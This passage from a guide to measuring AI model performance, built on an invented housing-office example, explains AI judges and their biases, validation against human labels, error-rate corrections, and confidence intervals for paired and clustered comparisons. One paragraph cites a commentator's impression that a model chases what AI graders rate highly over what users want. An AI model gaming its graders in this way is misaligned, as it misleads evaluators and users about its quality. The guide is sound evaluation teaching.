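| Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, stop sequences, safeguards and number of runs | Defaults differ between harnesses and providers |
| Every raw output | Others can check the scoring without running the model again |
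| Extraction and scoring rules, with the number of unreadable answers | A high score may rest on very few answers |
| AI judge's version, prompt, settings and outputs, if there is one | Judges make mistakes too |
| Excluded items, with reasons | Dropping hard or failed items raises the score |
| Purpose of each run (debugging, tuning or final) | Nobody should mistake a tuning score for the final one |

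Exclusions need particular care because only some are reasonable. In their standard procedure, Berriche and colleagues counted a model's unreadable answers as wrong but left out items where the judge's service failed. A harness that dropped both as "errors" would inflate the score of a model that gave unreadable answers.

The office is keeping its letters private, so it can't publish its full record. It could publish the settings, the code and a few invented letters, and let an outside reviewer inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

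Keeping the raw outputs also helps the office itself. Suppose its lawyer discovers that tenants have 10 days to object, not 14. If only the answer key was wrong, staff can fix it and rescore both models' saved replies. If the rules given to the models were wrong too, the office has to correct them and run the affected questions again.

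## Scoring open-ended answers with AI judges

Rescoring saved replies is quick when the right answer is a number of days. It is much slower when a tenant asks what to do about a broken boiler and a disputed rent bill, because many different replies would be correct. Evaluators have four main ways to score an answer:

| Method | What it can score | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Answers with one short correct form, such as a number or an option letter | Rejects correct answers in another form, and accepts correct answers that rest on bad reasoning |
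| Program checks | Outputs that software can run or measure, such as code | Pass work that is wrong in ways the check doesn't cover |
| Human ratings | Almost anything, if the raters know the subject | Raters are slow and expensive, and they misread, tire and disagree |
| AI judge | Almost any text, in large volumes | Can repeat the same mistake across thousands of answers |

ScienceAgentBench, one of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, shows how much a score depends on what the grading program checks. In this benchmark, models write programs for 102 scientific data tasks. In one setup, a Claude model's programs ran properly on 92.2% of the tasks but completed only 32.4% of the tasks correctly. Checking only whether the programs ran would have given a score almost three times as high.

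The methods also work well together. For a question about an eviction notice, software can check that the reply mentions the deadline, and the AI judge can assess whether it applies the right rule to the tenant's facts.

### How a judge works

An AI judge receives a question, an answer and a rubric, which is a set of written scoring criteria, and returns a verdict. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses expert-written grading guidance for what it calls long-form tasks, in which a model must give a user helpful instructions in a scientific setting. Once the guidance is written, software can score answers quickly and cheaply.

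A vague rubric ("Is this reply helpful?") leaves the judge to apply a standard that nobody has written down. In the invented example, the housing office could turn its rulings into questions with yes-or-no answers:

- Does the reply give the rule in the reference answer?
- Does it give the deadline, if there is one?
- Does it avoid assuming facts that the tenant left out?
- Does it avoid referring the tenant to staff when the rules settle the question?

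Averaging the four answers would give 75% to a reply that omits an eviction deadline, even though the office counts that reply as wrong. The office should therefore pass a reply only if all four answers are yes.

A judge can choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Pairwise comparisons suit qualities that are hard to put on a scale, such as clarity, but a model can win most of them and still get most deadlines wrong. The office needs a score for each reply to decide which ones an officer must check.

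Some evaluators use several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges each make mistakes on 20% of answers, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20%. Judges from one developer may well make similar mistakes, so adding more of them may help less than adding independent judges would.

### Biases

AI judges came into wide use in 2023, and researchers soon reported that they tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it was longer, or because it came from their own model family. The bias sizes measured then are no guide to today's judges, which are very different models, but evaluators should still test for all three biases.

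The order of the options still strongly affects an AI judge's verdict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave current models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, enough to turn a 60% preference for one proposal into a 65% preference for the other. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. This removes the bias toward one position but doesn't make the judge better at comparing the proposals. Even after averaging, models more sensitive to order tended to agree less with the researchers.

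Length bias is harder to isolate, because a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. Evaluators can test for it by padding some answers with sentences that add nothing and checking whether the verdicts change. A judge may give its own family high marks because those answers are better, so evaluators need human labels to test for family bias. With these labels, they can check whether the judge passes more bad answers from its own family than from others, and whether a judge from another family does the same.

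Baig and colleagues also found that judges gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt that had inspired it, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on that. When both proposals came from the same prompt, the judges' explanations suggested that the prompt had driven the choice 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, although this result is based on only 18 pairs.

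The tested model can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. But if a model has learned to get high ratings from AI graders, a judge will accept more of its bad answers than of another model's, which biases the comparison in its favour.

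### Checking a judge against people

Before trusting a judge, evaluators should draw a random sample of answers from each tested model and ask people who know the subject to label them. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or which model wrote the answer.

The simplest comparison is how often the judge and the people agree, but a high percentage can mean very little. Suppose housing officers and a judge each pass 900 of the same 1,000 replies. If the judge had picked its 900 at random, the two would still agree on about 82%, because most replies would pass both times. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

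kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the observed agreement is 85%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, which is not much better than chance.

Evaluators also need separate error rates for good and bad answers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. In this example, the judge and the officers each passed 900 replies, so the 150 disagreements must split evenly. The judge therefore rejects 75 of the 900 good replies and passes 75 of the 100 bad ones. Its sensitivity is 0.92, but its specificity is only 0.25, so it would be poor at catching bad replies even though it agrees with the officers 85% of the time.

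Validation covers only the property that people checked. Zhang and colleagues give the example of SurGE, a benchmark for AI-written literature surveys. Experts' rankings supported its automatic scores for structure and content, but nobody had validated its separate scores for citations. They also cite research in which a judge agreed with experts on which systems were better but agreed less on individual answers. This can happen because errors on individual answers partly cancel out when scores are averaged. Such a judge may be good enough to choose between two models but not to decide which replies an officer should hold back.

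Evaluators should repeat the check whenever they change the judge, including its version, prompt or reasoning effort. They also need to repeat it when the tested model changes, because a new model may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises using the same grader for every model in a comparison.

The housing office may not need an AI judge for its first decision. Testing two models on 400 questions produces 800 replies, which officers could score in about 27 hours at two minutes each. A judge becomes more useful when the office repeats the test after every update, and the office could then validate it against the officers' scores from the first round.

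### Correcting the judged rate

The share of answers that a judge passes includes some bad answers and leaves out some good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error with a formula from 1978 that researchers also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

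Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 70% of Model X's answers and 64% of Model Y's. (These models and numbers are invented and have nothing to do with the housing office.) The corrected rates are:

- **Model X:** (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.75 = 66.7%
- **Model Y:** (0.64 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.44/0.75 = 58.7%

To check the first result, suppose Model X gives 1,000 answers, of which 667 are good. The judge passes 95% of the good answers (about 633) and 20% of the 333 bad ones (about 67). That makes 700, which matches the judged rate of 70%.

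This judge overstates any true rate below 80%, because bad answers that pass outnumber good answers that fail, and it understates any rate above 80%. It also makes models look more alike, so correcting its verdicts widens the gap between X and Y from 6 points to 8. As long as the judge has the same error rates for both models and does better than chance, the correction can't change which one scores higher.

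Now suppose Model X's bad answers are more polished than Model Y's, and the judge rejects only 70% of them. Model X's corrected rate is then (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 61.5%, and its lead over Model Y shrinks from 8 points to 2.9. If the judge rejected only 65% of Model X's bad answers, the corrected rate would be 58.3%, slightly below Model Y's.

A small human-labelled sample can easily miss such a difference. A random sample of 90 answers from a model that is right two-thirds of the time contains only about 30 bad ones. On a sample that size, a judge with a true specificity of 0.80 will have a measured specificity of 0.70 or lower about one time in eight.

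Lee and colleagues calculate how many human labels a precise estimate needs. In one example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and passes 30% of answers. Even with unlimited judged answers, evaluators need about 200 human labels, split evenly between good and bad answers, to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. The method starts with about ten labelled answers of each kind, then directs the remaining labelling to whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Choosing answers to label by the judge's verdicts, for example by adding more that it rejected, distorts the estimated error rates unless evaluators reweight the sample.

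#### When error rates differ between models

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the judged rate, by about 1.3 times when J is 0.75 and about 11 times when J is 0.09.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for two judges marking two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key.

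| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 12B's answers | J for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling good answers from bad ones for Gemma 3 than for the other model. Family bias is an unlikely explanation, because Mistral Large comes from a different developer and showed almost the same gap as the Gemma judge. When Fiedler corrected one comparison with a single set of error rates for both models, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The judges did better in mathematics, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts still put the two models 4.6 points apart, when their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points in the opposite direction.

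This affects whether evaluators can label one set of answers and reuse the judge's error rates for other models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for a different mix of answers if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's biology results show that this condition can fail badly. Anyone comparing two models should therefore label a sample from each and report J for both, until they have evidence that the judge's error rates are similar for the two models. If J is low for either model, no formula will make the comparison trustworthy, and the evaluators need a better judge or more human labels.

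### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them go further. Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge labels:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judged rate on the other answers − judged rate on the sample)

Suppose officers label 100 replies from one model and pass 64. The judge passes 68 of the same replies and 70% of another 1,000 that nobody has labelled. Because the judge's pass rate is slightly lower on the labelled replies, they were probably slightly harder than average. If λ is 1, the estimate rises by the full two points, from 64% to 66%.

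Evaluators choose the weight λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts have little to do with the human labels, λ is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the human rate. A poor judge therefore does little harm but saves little work. When two-thirds of the answers are good and the judge scores a very large number of them with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 250 would without a judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65, the equivalent is only about 109.

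The labelled replies have to be a random sample of the answers the evaluators want to measure. If the officers label only easy letters, the estimate can be wrong, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula when the labelled answers come from a different mix. In Fiedler's simulations, however, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model, remained reliable as the judge got worse. The correction formula with shared error rates did not, and when J differed between the models by 0.3, its estimates were further from the truth than the raw verdicts. For choosing between two models, prediction-powered inference with fresh labels for each is usually safer.

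### Where judges fall short

Checking a reply against a housing rule is fairly easy because the judge is given the rule. Judging whether a research proposal is promising is much harder, and Baig and colleagues set out to test this. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

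The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model scored within the range expected from chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Its agreement was 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts.

The models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although Baig and colleagues describe both as at the frontier on general agent benchmarks. So a model that does well on other tasks may still judge research poorly. The lowest score was about 41%, which could be bad luck on a small test or a sign that the model consistently favours something the researchers don't value.

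The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, so they aren't independent. The human figure is also an estimate. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

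The researchers also held discussions before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone. Before these discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. The results are still good evidence against letting a current model choose research proposals unsupervised, but they don't show that a lone researcher would have done better.

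### When experts disagree

An AI judge can't match the experts if they disagree with one another. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear links to the prompt or ignorance of earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, and the rest had miscellaneous causes.

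Clearer text and a second reading can fix many of the mistakes in the first group. Discussion also helps somewhat, but it can lead two people to agree on a view that nobody else holds. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53% to 49% overall, and rose only for judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

Keeping only confident judgements with large score gaps produces cleaner labels, but it also removes the contested cases. A judge that does well on the remaining cases may still do badly on the contested ones. If those matter in practice, evaluators should keep them and report their results separately.

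Another option is to replace opinions with measurable outcomes. *TastyBench* ranks research papers by how quickly they gather citations, which requires no experts. But a fashionable topic or a famous author can also attract citations. Measured outcomes may also capture something different from expert opinion. In MLRC-Bench, a set of machine-learning research competitions reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well it worked.

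If experts still disagree after reading carefully, there may be no single true rate for a formula to estimate. Lee and colleagues assume that people have already settled their disagreements by an agreed procedure. Evaluators who have no such procedure can score the models against each expert's labels separately and check whether the same model always wins. They should also report how often the experts agree with one another, because a judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without that comparison. If two experts agree 77% of the time, a judge that agrees with an expert 75% of the time does almost as well as a second expert.

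At the housing office, the lawyer can settle disagreements over what a rule requires. But no authority can settle whether a reply is too brusque to send, so when officers disagree about that, the office should report how many of them would have sent it.

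## Calculating uncertainty and comparing two models

In the invented example, the housing office has now scored all the replies. Model A answered 328 of the 400 questions correctly (82%) and Model B answered 312 (78%). Model A is 4 points ahead, but different letters, or a second run of the same questions, would have given slightly different scores. The office needs to know whether A would probably still be ahead. The statistics for this are old and fairly simple, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes their adoption as uneven.

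### Accuracy on this test and on questions like these

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions the test could have included.

Benchmark accuracy is sometimes enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to learn those particular answers. The housing office needs generalized accuracy, because next month's tenants will write different letters. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can therefore differ significantly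 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) estimates generalized accuracy by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. This assumption suits the office if it drew its letters at random. It is weaker for a benchmark whose makers picked questions because models failed them, since it's unclear what larger set those questions represent. The formulas can't correct a biased sample, so the office's results still apply only to tenants who write letters.

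### The standard error of a score

Give each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and let p be the model's true accuracy. A single score is 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error (SE), which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true accuracy, is the square root of the result:

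SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/400), or 1.9 points, for Model A and 2.1 points for Model B. With several hundred independent questions, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so Model A's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.2% to 85.8%. The 95% is a property of the method, meaning that if the office repeated the exercise many times with new letters, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true accuracy.

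This formula applies only to answers scored as right or wrong. If the scoring gives partial credit, evaluators should calculate the variance from the scores themselves, because p(1 − p) is usually too large.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If the two models had answered different questions, the variance of the gap between their scores would be the sum of the two scores' variances. The standard error of the gap would be √(1.92² + 2.07²), or about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. Since the interval includes zero, the office couldn't rule out that the models are equally good.

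But both models answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to hurt both. The office can use this by counting how often they agree:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 288 | 40 |
| **Model A wrong** | 24 | 48 |

The 336 questions on which the models did equally well don't favour either one. For a paired comparison, the office gives each question a difference of 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The average difference is (40 − 24)/400, or 4 points, as before. The variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average:

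64/400 − 0.04² = 0.1584

The standard error is then √(0.1584/400), or 2.0 points, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. Pairing has halved the variance, as doubling the number of questions would, but requires no extra data.

This gain is typical. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that unpaired comparisons needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired ones. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula for the number of questions is paired.) Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. Here the standard errors are 2.0 points for the difference and 1.9 for one model's score.

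The paired interval only just excludes zero, and a different test leads to a different conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 64 questions on which they differed would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24, in either direction, would then be about 0.06. This probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. The interval relies on an approximation, while the coin-toss calculation is exact but slightly cautious.

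Kotawala found the same conflict on a public leaderboard. Two models were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. A p-value this close to the 0.05 threshold is weak evidence whichever side it falls on. Evaluators should choose their test before they see the scores, or they may pick the one that gives the answer they want.

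### Questions that come in groups

These calculations treat the office's 400 questions as independent, but the office learns less from five questions about one letter than from five questions about different letters, because one misreading of that letter can affect all five answers.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. To calculate it, the office would subtract the average difference from each question's difference, add up the five results for each letter and square each total. It would then sum these squares over all 80 letters, take the square root and divide by 400.

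Squaring the total for each letter accounts for the grouping of questions. Suppose Model A answers all five questions about one letter correctly and Model B answers none correctly. Ignoring the small adjustment for the average, the letter contributes 5², or 25, whereas five separate questions would contribute 1² each, or 5 in total.

Grouping related questions can raise the standard error substantially. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. For RACE-H, another reading test, grouping raised the standard error by only 10%.

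A simpler formula, called the design effect, shows what drives the correction. When each source has m questions, grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results from the same source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With five questions per letter and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The housing office's interval then widens to between −0.6 and 8.6 points, which includes zero again.

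For a comparison, ρ has to describe the differences between the two models' scores, not each model's scores. If both models misread a letter, that adds nothing to the differences, but if only one does, five differences can shift at once. Even a small ρ can greatly increase the variance when groups are large. Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. For one pair of models, a ρ of 0.036 multiplied the variance by 31.5.

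#### More letters or more questions per letter

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of the number of sources on GSM-Symbolic scores, where each source is a template that produces a group of question variants. One model's score on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10. With only 10 templates, evaluators could see a 10-point gap between equally good models.

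The design effect shows what the office would gain from different plans if ρ were 0.1:

| Letters | Questions per letter | Total questions | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 286 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 421 |
| 160 | 5 | 800 | 571 |

Asking ten questions about each of the 80 letters is barely better than asking one question about each of 400 letters. New letters take longer to prepare, since staff have to remove personal details and work out the facts, so five questions per letter may still be a sensible compromise.

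Correcting for grouping becomes unreliable when there are too few sources. Qiu tried correcting for it by repeatedly resampling whole templates. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. The office's 80 letters should be enough for its main comparison, but if only 20 of them concern evictions, the office should be more careful about a separate result for those.

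### How many questions a comparison needs

Evaluators can calculate in advance how large a test must be to detect a gap that matters to them. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. In 20% of tests, the observed gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap by chance. Evaluators therefore have an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a true gap of 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

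If V is the variance of the difference on a single question, the standard error is √(V/n). Setting the gap δ equal to 2.80√(V/n) and solving for n gives Miller's formula for 80% power:

n = 2.80² × V/δ²

For the housing office, V is 0.1584 and δ is 0.04, so it would need about 780 independent questions. Because its questions are grouped by letter, it needs 1.4 times as many, about 1,090, or 218 letters with five questions each. With its 80 letters, the office had only about a 40% chance of detecting a real 4-point gap, so an interval that includes zero is poor evidence that the models are equally good. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power was about 6.6 points.

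The number of questions needed depends heavily on V, which evaluators have to estimate from earlier results or a small trial. In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly uses a V of 1/9. Its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. It also assumes that a model's score on a question never varies between runs. With one right-or-wrong answer per question and the same spread of difficulty, the test would need about 3,600 questions, so 1,000 is not a safe general rule.

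Many published rankings rely on tests that are too small by this standard. Kotawala tested whether MMLU-Pro was large enough to detect, with 80% power, gaps as big as those displayed between the top ten models on a leaderboard. It was too small for four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, and for six once the calculation allowed for grouping by subject. Across the four smaller benchmarks, it was too small for all seven gaps of 2 points or less and large enough for every gap above 5 points. A similar test could easily have put close neighbours in a different order, though this doesn't mean the published rankings are wrong.

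### When the test is small

The multiplier 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation can fail badly when there are few questions. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

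Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often such intervals are wrong. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all, and they repeated this five times. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own questions, had similar problems.

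Two alternatives worked well for a single model. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed score. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of accuracies considered plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, s correct answers out of n give a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. For 19 out of 20, the middle 95% of this distribution is almost the same as the Wilson interval.

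The Bayesian approach has a larger advantage in more complicated designs. In simulations with grouped questions, clustered standard errors also failed on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at every test size. Paired comparisons gave similar results.

These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues mostly drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the methods used as their prior. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. They don't give a firm cut-off for when a test is large enough, and deliberately avoided implying one in their title.

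At 400 questions the choice of interval hardly matters. Model A's Wilson interval is 77.9% to 85.5%, only 0.3 points lower than the usual one at each end. Grouping by letter changes the interval much more. But if the office reports accuracy on a topic with only 20 questions, it should use one of the alternatives to the usual interval.

Bayesian methods can also estimate the probability that A is better than B, which a confidence interval doesn't provide. With a uniform prior on A's share of the questions where the models differ, and assuming those questions are independent, the probability is about 98%. Allowing for grouping by letter lowers it to roughly 96%. If the models cost the same and make equally harmful mistakes, A is still the better choice, even though the clustered interval includes zero.

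### What repeated runs can and can't fix

A model's score varies for two reasons. Its answer to a question may change from run to run, and another sample of questions might be easier or harder. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces the first kind of variation but not the second.

Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6, so K runs per question give a total of

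1/12 + 1/(6K)

Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Evaluators should average the runs for each question before calculating the standard error. Counting five runs of 400 questions as 2,000 independent answers would make the result look far more precise than it is.

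Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs is typically larger than variation between questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability. Averaging over runs can therefore help a lot. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, for typical models that get about half the questions right, a gap has to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2–4 points with both. Wang used data only from tests of correctness and did not correct for grouped questions.

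Suppose that half of the 0.1584 variance in the housing office's test comes from differences between runs, and that these differences are independent from question to question. If the gap stayed at 4 points, running each model five times would narrow the clustered interval from (−0.6, 8.6) points to (0.1, 7.9). Unlimited runs would only narrow it to (0.3, 7.7). Officers would need about 133 hours to score the 4,000 replies from five runs, at two minutes each. Testing both models on 218 letters would take about 73 hours of scoring and cover more kinds of problem, but staff would have to prepare the extra letters.

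Setting the temperature to zero is not a good substitute for averaging over repeated runs. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero would always get a question right if its chance of doing so at the original temperature was above one half, and always get it wrong otherwise. This would remove the variation between runs but triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over runs couldn't reduce that. The model would also behave differently from the one users get, unless they use it at temperature zero too.

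### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues demonstrate another way to estimate generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model, which is closely related to item response theory. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses one for a study in which language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. Applied to correct answers, its formula is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β + γ + r

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and α is a starting level. β depends on the language model, γ on the question and r on the paper. The left side is the log-odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. A hard paper with an r of −1 would lower one model's chance of a correct answer from 80% to about 60%, and another's from 95% to about 88%.

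The analysis estimates a separate β for every language model but treats the values of r as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. It can therefore estimate how much papers vary, including those outside the study. For the housing office, r would be the difficulty of a letter.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower. The analysis also estimates how hard each question is, which can help find faulty ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the language models.

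Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The language models were fairly consistent on each question in the first task, which asks about small tables of data, but did much better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on each question in the second task, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, but their scores varied less between questions. Extra questions would therefore help more on the first task and extra runs more on the second.

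The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. One is that the random effects follow a normal distribution. Another, in the formula above, is that a hard paper lowers every language model's log-odds by the same amount. If only Model B struggled with long letters, the office's analysis would miss this unless someone added a term for it. NIST notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, and that this may reveal problems with the benchmark.

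*Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a set of slides, calls Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and recommends regression models, which can also handle ratings and partial credit. That criticism is fair for a large study with many models, repeated runs and several kinds of scoring. The office has only two models and 80 letters, so the paired, clustered calculation suits it better. It makes fewer assumptions, and an outsider can easily check it.

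### Comparing many models

When evaluators make many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, and a table of only ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If 20 independent comparisons all involve equally good models and each is tested at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs the threshold becomes about 0.001, and Kotawala calculates that evaluators need about 2.14 times as many questions to keep the same power. Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the differences reported as significant. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies either Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg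 to every pair of models, so evaluators cannot correct only for the comparisons they chose to report.

Evaluators who only need to compare models with one baseline can make fewer comparisons. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used Dunnett's test, which is designed for this, and found no evidence of a difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and any of four other models. This doesn't prove that the models are equally good.

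Choosing the top model also inflates its score, just as choosing the best of many prompts does, because the top scorer is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Economists call this the winner's curse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top scores on 14 benchmarks were inflated. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The two largest estimates came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

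To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average overstatement from 2.38 points to 0.73. It doesn't account for variation between runs or other causes of inflated scores, such as training on the test questions.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two of 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was overstated by 0.9 points and corrected it to 78.3%. They also placed 13 systems in a leading group that the benchmark couldn't reliably separate, and the group grew to 29 under the most cautious setting they tried. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Progress over the whole year could still be real, but a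 gain that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

If the housing office had started with ten assistants instead of two, it could use its 80 letters to choose the best two or three and then test those on new letters. The new scores would estimate each assistant's accuracy more fairly. If the office again chose the top scorer, that assistant's score would still tend to be too high, but by less than if the office had picked the best of all ten.

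## Testing agents that act over many steps

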